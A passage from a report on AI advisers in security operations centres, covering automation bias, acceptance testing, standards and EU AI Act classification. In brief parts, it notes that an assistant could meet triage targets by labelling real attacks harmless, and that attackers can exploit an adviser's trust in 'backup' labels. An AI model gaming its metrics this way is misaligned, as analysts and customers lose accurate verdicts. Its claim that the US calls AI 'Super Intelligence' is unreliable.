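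For Case B, L is 600,000 euros. If analysts catch 46% of false accusations, as the aware group did, a 50-euro review pays for itself when more than about 1 in 5,500 recommendations to isolate such a server is wrong. Locking an ordinary user's account for an hour has a much smaller L, so the case for review is weaker. L should also include harm to outsiders, such as the 8,000 people in Case A, because a company that counts only its own losses will check too little.

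Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose a related rule for deciding whether to escalate an alert. If p is now the chance that the alert is a real attack, closing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a missed attack. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. The two are equal when

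p = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the SOC should escalate any alert with at least a 9% chance of being real. The rule requires well-calibrated probabilities, so about 9% of alerts scored at 9% should turn out to be attacks. It also does not account for an investigator who looks at a real attack and misses it, which is what q measures. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their rule in a simulation with recorded network traffic and no human analysts.

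### What practitioners fear, and what they do

Interviews by Thurner and colleagues with 25 practitioners in 17 organisations suggest why review weakens in daily work. The researchers asked participants to rate five risks of using language models: invented information, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance highest, mainly because they feared it would lead to missed attacks. The ratings are opinions, and the researchers chose the five risks themselves.

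Participants named seven human factors behind over-reliance. Analysts with little expertise accept AI suggestions more readily than senior colleagues do. Constant use weakens analysts' ability to check for themselves, and as their trust grows, they gradually stop questioning the suggestions. Time pressure encourages shortcuts, and exhaustion leaves less energy for careful thought. A coherent explanation can persuade an analyst even when it is wrong. Analysts who share a decision with an AI system may also feel less personally accountable for it.

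One SOC manager described how people might gradually stop reviewing a model's output. They find that a model works in daily life and start using it at the SOC. It works there too, so one day they skip the review because that is easier. They skip it again, and eventually the model is making decisions that nobody chose to hand over. Some participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output.

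Participants discussed several safeguards that few or none of them used. Nearly all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model relevant documents to draw on, but only one reported using it. None had adapted a model to their own SOC through further training, although several recommended it. Human review was more common. One engineer said experienced colleagues cross-checked the output by hand. This limits how much work the AI can save. Some participants thought only experts could reliably spot the AI's errors, but others thought it helped junior staff most.

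The security chief who asked who is responsible for a language model's mistakes also imagined telling a customer that ransomware had locked its files because of such a mistake. The chief said customers would not care about the technology but "want accountability." Requiring an analyst to approve everything seems to settle who is responsible, but it may only shift the blame to the analyst.

### Whether expertise protects

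Many studies of automation bias use people who know little about the task and have little reason to care about it. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to explain the field's conflicting results. Several studies that found the bias had used paid online workers on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies of experts on tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no bias had also used experts on familiar tasks.

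*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a broadly similar result. It compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task with AI advice. When the advice was wrong on easy items, the cadets' odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after adjusting for factors such as age, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds.

But expertise doesn't remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Like the analysts in the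 Microsoft trial, these radiologists were specialists doing a task from their own profession.

Experience of the particular task may matter more than seniority. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience found a share of malicious emails 8 to 9 percentage points higher than more experienced analysts did. Bono suggests that junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported phishing. Their skill at detecting it may fade if an agent takes over the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it.

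### Judging first

One way to reduce automation bias is to have people reach their own judgement before they see the machine's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which covers measures that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and having a doctor name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. The main drawback, according to the paper, is that people often find the most effective measures frustrating.

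The evidence for cognitive forcing is fairly good but inconsistent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, lists it among the measures with positive effects. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in one-off decisions, cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But the same paper cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing measures failed, especially for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

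Making a judgement before seeing AI advice doesn't stop people from changing a correct answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw AI advice and could revise their estimates. In 560 assessments with advice, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. Those 38 are about 7% of all assessments with advice. This rate isn't comparable with the 46% in Microsoft's trial because it includes many assessments in which the AI was right. Time pressure didn't make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

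If an analyst records a verdict before seeing the AI's advice, a later investigator can also see whether the advice changed it. This takes too much effort to do for every alert, but a SOC could require it before analysts close alerts on critical systems or isolate a server.

### Second reviewers and explanations

A second reviewer may catch few of the errors the first one misses. If two reviewers each missed 46% of errors independently, both would miss only 21%, but in practice they may look at the same evidence, accept the same explanation or rely on each other. In another simulator experiment, Skitka found that two-person crews made just as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) examines social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task.

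*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* nevertheless lists second opinions among the measures that helped. A second person may be more useful when giving a separate opinion than when sharing the job of watching. To get that benefit, a SOC should hide the AI's verdict and the first analyst's decision from the second analyst.

In Skitka's crew experiment, telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. Teaching participants about automation bias reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but had no effect on errors of omission.

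If every recommendation carries the same warning, a reviewer can't tell which one to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians in which the warning varied with the case. Each physician assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average reliability rating from three different AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A SOC could use a similar signal to show reviewers which recommendations need the most scrutiny, although different models may all lack the same knowledge of a customer's network.

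Explanations are a less dependable remedy. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An explanation that cites a specific log entry can make checking easier, but one that only describes the activity as consistent with a backup gives the analyst a reason to stop looking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, also notes that explanations can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

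The type of explanation matters too. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students triaged simulated alerts with four kinds of display. Accuracy was 65% with a confidence score alone, 71% with a short written explanation, 78% when participants could see what would change the AI's recommendation, and 82% when they had a confidence score and could open a structured explanation. Written explanations were the quickest to use, but novices tended to trust them too much. The study was small and had no condition without explanations, and its author works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks.

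### Measuring whether review works

A SOC can measure its own catch rate instead of relying on other people's by inserting recorded attacks with wrong AI verdicts into the queue and counting how many its analysts catch. Bengio and colleagues call similar tests "reliance drills". With 100 planted errors, a SOC could estimate q to within about 10 percentage points. The errors should resemble the AI adviser's real mistakes, and analysts should not be able to recognise them as tests.

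A SOC can use blind samples to estimate p, the adviser's own error rate. It selects some alerts at random, and an analyst investigates them without seeing the AI's verdict. If the analyst and the AI disagree, another person investigates more thoroughly. Random selection matters because analysts who choose which advice to check will probably choose advice that already looks doubtful.

Confirming that errors are rare requires a very large sample. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 4,300 closures is wrong, a SOC whose reviewers catch every error would need to check about 13,000 closures and find none wrong. If its reviewers caught errors at the control group's rate, it would need to check nearly 16,000. At 20 blind reviews a day, checking 13,000 would take almost two years, and the vendor would probably have changed the model by then.

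## Testing an AI adviser before use, and the standards that apply

Real attacks are rare, so a SOC that measures an AI adviser's error rate only in live work will learn it slowly, while customers are exposed to the errors. An acceptance test is a quicker way to measure it. The SOC runs the adviser on alerts whose correct answers it already knows and compares the results with pass marks set in advance. Jajodia and colleagues found no established best practice for evaluating AI on security incidents, so each organisation has to design much of the test itself.

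### Permitted use and the cost of errors

The SOC begins by writing down what analysts may ask the adviser and what they may do with the answers. This description should be specific enough to test, such as "recommends whether to close file-access alerts, subject to an analyst's approval" rather than "helps with alerts". If analysts will also ask how to repair a server, the SOC needs a separate set of test questions, with answers marked by experts.

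The SOC then estimates the harm each kind of error could cause. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, recommends a similar starting point in a framework for its examiners. The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure, whatever the technology. A simple program that can initiate payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. In a SOC, a basic script that isolates servers may need more testing than a powerful chatbot that explains commands.

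Suppose the managed provider in Case A sees 50 real attacks a year across its customers, and a missed attack costs 400,000 euros on average. If analysts accept every verdict, an adviser that misses 1% of attacks costs the customers about 200,000 euros a year, and one that misses 5% costs them a million. The provider can use figures like these to justify its choice of pass mark.

### Labelled cases from past alerts

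The best test cases come from the organisation's own archive, because it reflects local routines such as backups. Each case needs the alert, the evidence available at the time and the correct verdict.

The verdict on an old ticket may be wrong. For nine days, the ticket in Case A would have described an attack as harmless, and an adviser tested on such tickets would get credit for repeating the SOC's mistakes. Later investigations can correct some labels, but simulated attacks provide more reliable ones because the SOC knows when each attack took place and which machines it involved. Jajodia and colleagues labelled their alerts similarly, by matching each alert's addresses, ports and time to traffic already known to be malicious or harmless.

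The SOC must also remove clues to the answer. Jajodia and colleagues renamed files such as "steal.pcap" and removed company names that a model might link to a published solution. In a SOC's archive, the clues are more likely to be closing notes and ticket categories. The SOC should keep local details that the adviser would have in real use.

The test evidence should also be as messy as real evidence. Jajodia and colleagues split their traffic recordings into pieces of about 10,000 packets, because the originals often exceeded 100,000 and models handle large files poorly. This was reasonable for a benchmark, but an adviser in live use may have to find the relevant part of a large recording itself.

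For Case A, the test should include real backups and simulated thefts that look like backups. Running these cases with and without the customer's backup schedule would show whether the adviser can tell them apart and whether it needs the schedule to do so.

### Separate pass marks

An adviser can have a high accuracy score and still be useless. In Microsoft's phishing trial, 11.8% of the reported emails were malicious, so an adviser that labelled every email harmless would have been 88% accurate while missing every malicious one.

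The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, has a similar weakness. One adviser might catch 80% of attacks with 99% of its warnings correct, while another catches 99% of attacks with 80% of its warnings correct. Both have an F1 score of about 0.88, but the first misses 20 times as many attacks. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft NIST guide by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), warns that accuracy often fails to show whether performance is adequate and that F1 can obscure the results an organisation cares about.

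The SOC should therefore set separate pass marks for missed threats, false alarms and costly actions. Suppose critical servers produce 1,000 harmless alerts a year and the adviser wrongly recommends isolation for 1% of them. If analysts accept all ten recommendations and each isolation costs as much as in Case B, the total is 6 million euros.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the pass mark for missed threats is 1%. An adviser that misses exactly 1% of attacks has a 0.99 chance of recognising any one of them. Its chance of recognising n attacks in a row is 0.99^n, if the attacks are independent. The SOC wants this chance to be no more than 5%:

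0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The test therefore needs 299 real attacks with no misses. An adviser that misses 1% of attacks or more would pass less than one time in 20 (0.99^299 is about 0.0495), which is what 95% confidence means here.

If the SOC draws cases at random and 11.8% are malicious, it needs about 2,500 labelled cases to get 299 attacks. If only 1% are malicious, it needs about 30,000. It can save work by collecting attacks on their own and adding a random sample of harmless alerts, as long as it calculates a separate error rate for each group.

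A test that allows no misses will also reject some good advisers. The SOC can allow one or two misses if it tests with more attacks. The table shows how many attacks are needed for the same 95% confidence, and how often an adviser with a true miss rate of 0.1% would pass.

| Misses allowed | Real attacks needed | Labelled cases if 11.8% are malicious | Chance that the 0.1% adviser passes |
|---|---|---|---|
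| 0 | 299 | about 2,500 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,000 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | about 5,300 | 97% |

The SOC must choose a row before testing. If it sees one miss in 299 attacks and then adds cases until the adviser passes, it no longer has 95% confidence in the result.

A weaker claim about an adviser's miss rate needs fewer test cases. To show that an adviser misses fewer than 5% of attacks, a tester needs 59 attacks without a miss. The SIABench triage test had 55 attacks, so even a perfect score would not quite have shown this.

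False alarms are easier to measure because harmless alerts are plentiful. With about 2,200 harmless cases and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the margin of error is just over one percentage point. Testing for very damaging errors still requires larger samples. To show that an adviser wrongly recommends isolating a critical server in fewer than one in 1,000 harmless alerts, the SOC would have to test it on 2,995 such alerts without it making that error.

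These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Three hundred alerts from one intrusion don't count as 300 independent cases, because an adviser that misunderstands the intrusion may get them all wrong. The freight company may never have 299 separate attacks. Its managed provider could pool attacks from many customers, but the company would still need a smaller test of its own routines, because good average results could hide a problem with its backups.

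### Repeated runs and a silent trial

Because an adviser's answers to the same case can vary, the SOC should run at least some cases several times. If the adviser misses a particular attack in one run out of five on average, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing the problem, and five runs have a 67% chance.

Repeated runs measure consistency but don't add to the sample size. Running 30 attacks ten times gives 300 answers but covers only 30 attacks. The SOC should also test with the settings that analysts will use. Jajodia and colleagues chose settings that minimised random variation, which makes models easier to compare but may make them look more consistent than they are in daily use.

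The next step is a silent trial, in which the adviser receives live alerts but the analysts on duty can't see its answers. As with blind samples, another analyst investigates any disagreements. The trial can reveal problems that old cases don't, such as delayed logs, missing permissions or a false alarm every time a backup runs.

A silent trial measures missed threats poorly. At 50 real attacks a year, a month-long trial would include about four. The analysts and the adviser may also miss the same attack, leaving no disagreement to investigate. The SOC therefore needs the labelled cases as well.

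### Release with limits

An adviser that passes should start with a narrow range of uses, perhaps recommending closures only for low-risk alerts. Megas and colleagues recommend human approval or a policy-based check before an AI system changes a network. They also suggest confidence thresholds to indicate when an output is reliable enough to act on. A threshold only works if the adviser's confidence scores are well calibrated.

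Megas and colleagues also want organisations to decide in advance what would make them withdraw an AI component, and to include restoring a validated model version in their incident plans. An organisation might withdraw an adviser because it missed an attack it should have recognised, or because analysts were rejecting its advice more often, which Megas and colleagues list as a useful warning sign.

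Restoring an older version doesn't undo actions taken on the newer one's advice. The SOC also needs a list of the alerts that analysts closed on that advice, so it can reopen them, and a rehearsed procedure for reconnecting isolated machines. In Case B, rehearsing the reconnection might have shortened the 14-hour stoppage. In Case A, reopening the alert could have prevented the ransomware attack only if someone had done it within nine days.

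### Rare attacks and later updates

The 299-attack calculation applies only to future attacks that resemble the test cases. If one attack in 1,000 is of a particular type, a random sample of 299 has a 74% chance of including none, so testing would usually not reveal that an adviser always misses that type. The archive also can't contain new types of attack, or old types that never triggered an alert.

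Attackers also adapt to the adviser. If they learn that it treats anything labelled "backup" as safe, they can use that label more often, and a miss rate based on last year's attacks will be too low. The SOC can look for such weaknesses by withholding whole families of attacks while it configures the adviser, then testing on those families. It can also ask security testers to invent new attacks or plant misleading labels. These tests can find failures, but they can't reliably estimate the miss rate for attacks nobody has thought of.

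An update can make even a good test result obsolete. Jajodia and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini failed to use its tools correctly until they changed its instructions, including by telling it to always make the required calls before responding. Performance improved, but a model's results can depend so much on its instructions that a badly chosen edit could make them worse. Megas and colleagues warn that even small changes to an AI system may introduce risks that can be found only by making the change and testing the result.

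The adviser therefore needs retesting after the vendor changes the model or its instructions, and after the SOC changes the data that the adviser receives. A change in the customer's routine can matter too. If the freight company moves its backups from 02:00 to 04:00, an adviser with the old schedule may mistake a theft at 02:10 for a backup. Megas and colleagues recommend recording changes to the model, its configuration and its training data. A SOC that buys its adviser can do this only if the vendor announces updates.

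The second test should take less work because the labelled cases already exist. But if the vendor or the SOC keeps adjusting the adviser until it passes the same cases, the result will be less informative. Some cases should stay secret, and the SOC should regularly replace others with recent attacks.

### Voluntary standards and Case A

A secure AI adviser can still be wrong. The assistant in Case A can mistake a theft for a backup even if no attacker has tampered with it. Much official guidance deals with tampering. For example, a draft that NIST (2026) released in November classifies attacks on AI agents and defences against them. The draft would help with Case A if the attacker had manipulated the assistant, but not if the assistant had simply misread the logs.

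Other voluntary guidance covers both security and correctness to some extent. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework applies to AI systems in general, and its Generative AI Profile adds advice on systems that produce text, images and other content. The Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains security standards for payment cards, has published guidance for assessors who use AI to check whether companies meet those standards.

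| Guidance | Securing AI | Correctness of AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Includes security and resilience among the qualities of a trustworthy system | Asks organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable in conditions similar to its actual use |
| Generative AI Profile (2024) | Lists information security as a risk | Lists confident false output and over-reliance by users as further risks |
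| Cyber AI Profile (2025 draft) | Covers the protection of models, agents and data under "Secure" | Covers the evaluation and review of AI used in cyber defence under "Defend" |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Requires a process for managing AI risks, which can include security | Includes testing and monitoring among its controls, with criteria set by the organisation |
| PCI guidance on AI in assessments (2025) | Covers the protection of clients' data | Leaves human assessors responsible for checking AI output and reaching conclusions |

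In Case A, an organisation following the AI Risk Management Framework would document that analysts use the assistant to recognise backups, then test it under conditions like those at the freight company. Using the Generative AI Profile, it would also consider the risk that the assistant confidently states a false conclusion and a busy analyst accepts it. Both documents describe the problem well, but neither specifies how many thefts the test should include or how many the assistant may miss. NIST was revising the framework in December 2025, according to Megas and colleagues.

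The Cyber AI Profile comes closest to Case A because it discusses AI triage directly. Megas and colleagues recommend evaluating defensive AI before deployment to see whether it is mature enough for its intended purpose, reviewing its incident classifications, and escalating mistakes to human analysts. A provider that followed this advice would have tested the assistant on file-access alerts and checked a sample of those it labelled harmless.

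None of these recommendations sets a maximum error rate, and some of the draft's examples could mislead a SOC. Its sample goals for AI include fewer false alarms and faster triage. An assistant could achieve both by labelling more alerts harmless, including real attacks. The draft advises organisations to choose measures that suit their goals, but its example is an organisation that cares much more about false alarms than missed threats. The costs in Case A and Case B suggest that the freight company should care more about missed threats.

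The draft also offers little help with buying an adviser. It states only that "standard cybersecurity practices apply" when assessing critical suppliers of defensive AI. Reviewers found this phrase ambiguous, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). One proposed definition included a reminder to apply safeguards to an AI system's outputs and actions so that results "remain verifiable and actionable". NIST preferred a definition without that reminder. It also preferred to remove the draft's priority rankings, because priorities differ between sectors and change quickly.

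The December 2025 text is still a preliminary draft. It attracted more than 1,400 comments, and NIST planned to publish a fuller public draft in 2026. In November 2026, the project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, because the US government now calls AI "Super Intelligence". Organisations may want to follow the draft anyway. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says the draft could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs.

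ISO/IEC 42001 requires a certified organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems, assign responsibilities and monitor performance. If the certificate covered the assistant in Case A, an auditor could ask the vendor for its test plan and evidence that it had followed the plan. The auditor wouldn't normally decide whether the plan included enough thefts that looked like backups. A vendor's certificate also provides no evidence about how the managed provider configured the assistant or how much time the provider's analysts had.

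The PCI guidance covers assessors who use AI to review a company's documents or draft findings, so it wouldn't apply to the analyst who closed the alert in Case A. A SOC could still borrow its central rule, that AI is a tool and the human professional remains responsible for the conclusion. But the analyst already had that responsibility and still closed the alert in three minutes.

### What a certificate shows

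A buyer should check whether a certificate or audit report covers a management system, a control or a measured error rate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found that an organisation's management system, meaning its procedures for managing AI, met the standard. An audit of a control might show that an analyst approved every closure. Only a test result, such as no misses in 299 attacks for a named version of the adviser, provides an error rate.

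The provider in Case A could have held a management certificate and passed an audit of its approval process, because an analyst did approve the wrong advice.

There is a good case for certification because few customers can inspect a vendor's procedures themselves, and an independent auditor can find missing tests or unclear responsibilities. A test result goes out of date when the vendor updates the model, but a sound management system should prompt a new test. Such a system can also help an organisation respond to new kinds of attack, which no archive of past cases covers.

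Certification doesn't test whether the advice is accurate. Each organisation sets its own performance criteria, so two vendors could hold the same certificate even if one's product misses 1% of attacks and the other's misses 20%. A customer that treats the certificate as evidence of accuracy may check the advice less carefully, which would make automation bias worse.

Certification is therefore most useful as evidence that the vendor will keep testing. The freight company should ask its provider for the test report to see whether the adviser can recognise an attack, including the version tested, the number of real attacks and the number missed. It should also ask whether any of those attacks looked like one of the company's backups.

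## Which regulations apply, and where their duties stop

Voluntary standards leave each organisation to decide how often its AI adviser may be wrong. Few laws deal directly with wrong advice. The EU AI Act regulates AI systems, but most of its duties apply only to those it classes as high-risk. Security laws, such as the EU's NIS2 directive, regulate organisations, whatever tools their analysts use. Most AI advisers in a SOC are probably not high-risk, so the organisations using them have duties mainly under security law. Many of these organisations must report serious incidents, but they don't have to mention that someone followed wrong AI advice.

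### Is the adviser a high-risk system?

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. In Cases A and B, the product vendor is the provider and the managed security provider is the deployer.

An organisation can classify an adviser by working through five questions:

1. Is it an AI system? If not, the Act doesn't apply.
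2. What does the vendor present it as being for? Its classification depends on this intended purpose.
3. Does that purpose appear in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses? For security tools, the most relevant entry is critical infrastructure.
4. Is the adviser a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one?
5. Has anyone changed its purpose since the vendor sold it? That party may take on the vendor's duties.

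The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as recommendations. A language model does this, but a fixed rule that fires whenever a computer contacts a listed address probably doesn't.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose depends on its instructions, technical documents, contracts and advertising. If a vendor markets a general-purpose system for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system may count as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes that use. The guidelines could affect public chatbots, which most practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' interviews reported using in their SOC.

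The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. It extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft predates a July amendment that changed the definition of a safety component.

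### Critical infrastructure and Recital 55

Annex III includes AI systems intended as safety components in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu), part of the Act's preamble, describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. The recital excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes".

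The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the Annex III entry on safety components narrowly. A safety component must itself perform a protective function, such as detecting a dangerous condition, stopping equipment or supervising another safety system. Its user must also be a critical entity, meaning an organisation that an EU country has formally identified as critical under a separate directive. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that the same AI system therefore falls outside the entry when an organisation without this status uses it.

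The freight company doesn't meet these conditions. In the Commission's draft, "road traffic" covers road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems, not companies that carry goods. The assistant in Cases A and B also seems to serve only cybersecurity. The draft's examples of excluded tools include decoy systems that attract attackers and tools that detect unauthorised access or suspicious email addresses.

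Other entries in Annex III could still apply to a security tool. One covers systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour, which might include software that scores staff as possible insider threats. Another covers remote biometric identification. The Commission's examples include matching the rhythm of someone's typing to identify who wrote a fraudulent message, although the draft excludes biometric systems that serve only cybersecurity or data protection.

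### An assistant that also affects operations

The word "solely" matters when a security tool is also used for other work. Suppose an electricity distributor that is a critical entity buys an assistant to watch its network for intruders. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, places cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks outside the high-risk class. The monitoring system in that example works independently of the technology that controls the grid.

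The distributor then connects the assistant to its control systems and uses it to recommend which substations to disconnect when readings look abnormal. The assistant is no longer used only for cybersecurity, and it resembles one of the Commission's high-risk examples, a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures.

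But a system outside the cybersecurity exclusion is high-risk only if it also has a direct safety function. The Commission's examples are hard to reconcile on this point. In one, the Commission excludes a system that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, because it only enriches the operator's decision. An adviser that proposes actions for approval could be classed as doing the same or as having a direct safety function. The distributor would have a better case for exclusion if a separate safety system could prevent the harm, since the draft takes backups into account.

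The draft also treats protection against intruders inconsistently. It excludes components designed only to prevent damage by third parties, but it includes cameras and radar that guard the perimeter of an electricity site. The Commission reasons that these directly protect physical equipment, but an attacker in the control network could damage the same equipment without crossing the perimeter.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, adds to the uncertainty. It defines a safety function as one intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance, automation and quality control. However, under Article 6(1b), which has no exception for cybersecurity, a system still qualifies as a safety component if its failure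 would endanger health and safety.

Suppose a water company's AI adviser misses an intruder, who then changes the dose of a chemical in the drinking water. A regulator could argue that the adviser's failure endangered health and that an article of the Act outweighs a recital. The vendor could reply that the intruder created the danger, and that Parliament and the Council wanted to keep the high-risk class from becoming too broad. The vendor's argument is probably stronger because it gives Recital 55 some effect. But a vendor that relies on it should document its reasoning, since a court may disagree.

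Under Article 25, a managed security provider that changes an ordinary assistant's purpose so that it becomes a high-risk system takes on the vendor's duties for that system. The amendment requires the original vendor to cooperate, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

### Security components of regulated products

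An AI system can also be high-risk under Article 6(1), even if it is unrelated to critical infrastructure. To qualify, it must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require a conformity assessment by an outside body. The listed laws cover medical devices, lifts, toys and radio equipment, including devices that use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

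The European Commission interprets Recital 55's exclusion as applying only to critical infrastructure. A cybersecurity component of a regulated product can therefore be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. False negatives and false positives both count as failures. The danger must be real in the context of the product, and purely financial loss and reputational harm don't count. The AI system may be supplied as a software update, add-on or remote service.

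An insulin pump might have an AI component that blocks suspicious commands. A missed attack could lead to an overdose, and a false alarm could block a dose the patient needs. If the pump requires an outside assessment for health reasons, the component would probably be high-risk. A similar component that protects only billing data probably wouldn't be.

The rules for radio equipment are less clear. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an earlier Commission document that treated AI cybersecurity components of connected devices as high-risk. The components kept this status even if the manufacturer could self-assess the device by following harmonised standards.

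The July amendment narrows that interpretation. Under Article 6(1c), an outside assessment doesn't count if a product needs it solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. The amendment's examples concern radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference. On this wording, a home router that needs an assessment only because of privacy or network-security risks should also fall outside the high-risk class, although the amendment doesn't mention such risks.

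These rules concern device manufacturers more than SOCs. An AI adviser that reads logs from hundreds of products isn't usually a component of any of them.

### What high-risk status would add

Six articles of the AI Act contain the main duties relevant to a missed threat. The table shows how these duties would apply to Case A if the assistant were high-risk.

| Article | Duty | Likely effect in Case A |
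|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically | There would be a log of the assistant's activity |
| 14 | The vendor designs the system for effective human oversight, including awareness of automation bias | The analyst should have been able to interpret and reject the label |
| 15 | The system has an appropriate level of accuracy, which the vendor declares in the instructions | The managed provider could have compared the declared accuracy with its own pass mark |
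| 19 | The vendor keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Those logs would have survived the nine days before the ransomware attack |
| 26 | The deployer follows the instructions, gives oversight to competent people with enough support, monitors the system and keeps its logs | The managed provider would have had to justify giving one analyst a queue of 60 alerts |
| 73 | The vendor reports serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days | The vendor might have had to report the wrong label |

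These duties still wouldn't guarantee good advice. Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy without setting a maximum error rate, so the managed provider would need its own acceptance test. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, but an analyst with three minutes for an alert may not do so.

Article 73 applies only to serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, which might cover the exposure of personal data in Case A. The vendor must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Without this rule, a vendor could replace the model before anyone had reproduced the error.

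Under the July amendment, some vendors that build a system on their own general-purpose model will report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Vendors of systems that are high-risk because of critical infrastructure or product law would instead report failures to national authorities.

A few duties apply even to systems that aren't high-risk. Article 4 requires vendors and SOCs to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though since the amendment they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. A SOC could still use this duty as a reason to teach analysts about automation bias, since such training reduced some errors in one of Skitka's experiments. Article 50 requires vendors to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, as it is to an analyst who opens an AI assistant. Developers of general-purpose models must give vendors information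 about a model's capabilities and limitations. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendment didn't postpone the duties for these models.

### When the high-risk rules start

The amendment postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for systems in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, but its reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, and no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

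Parliament and the Council postponed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow an official harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. By October 2026, only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated that month.

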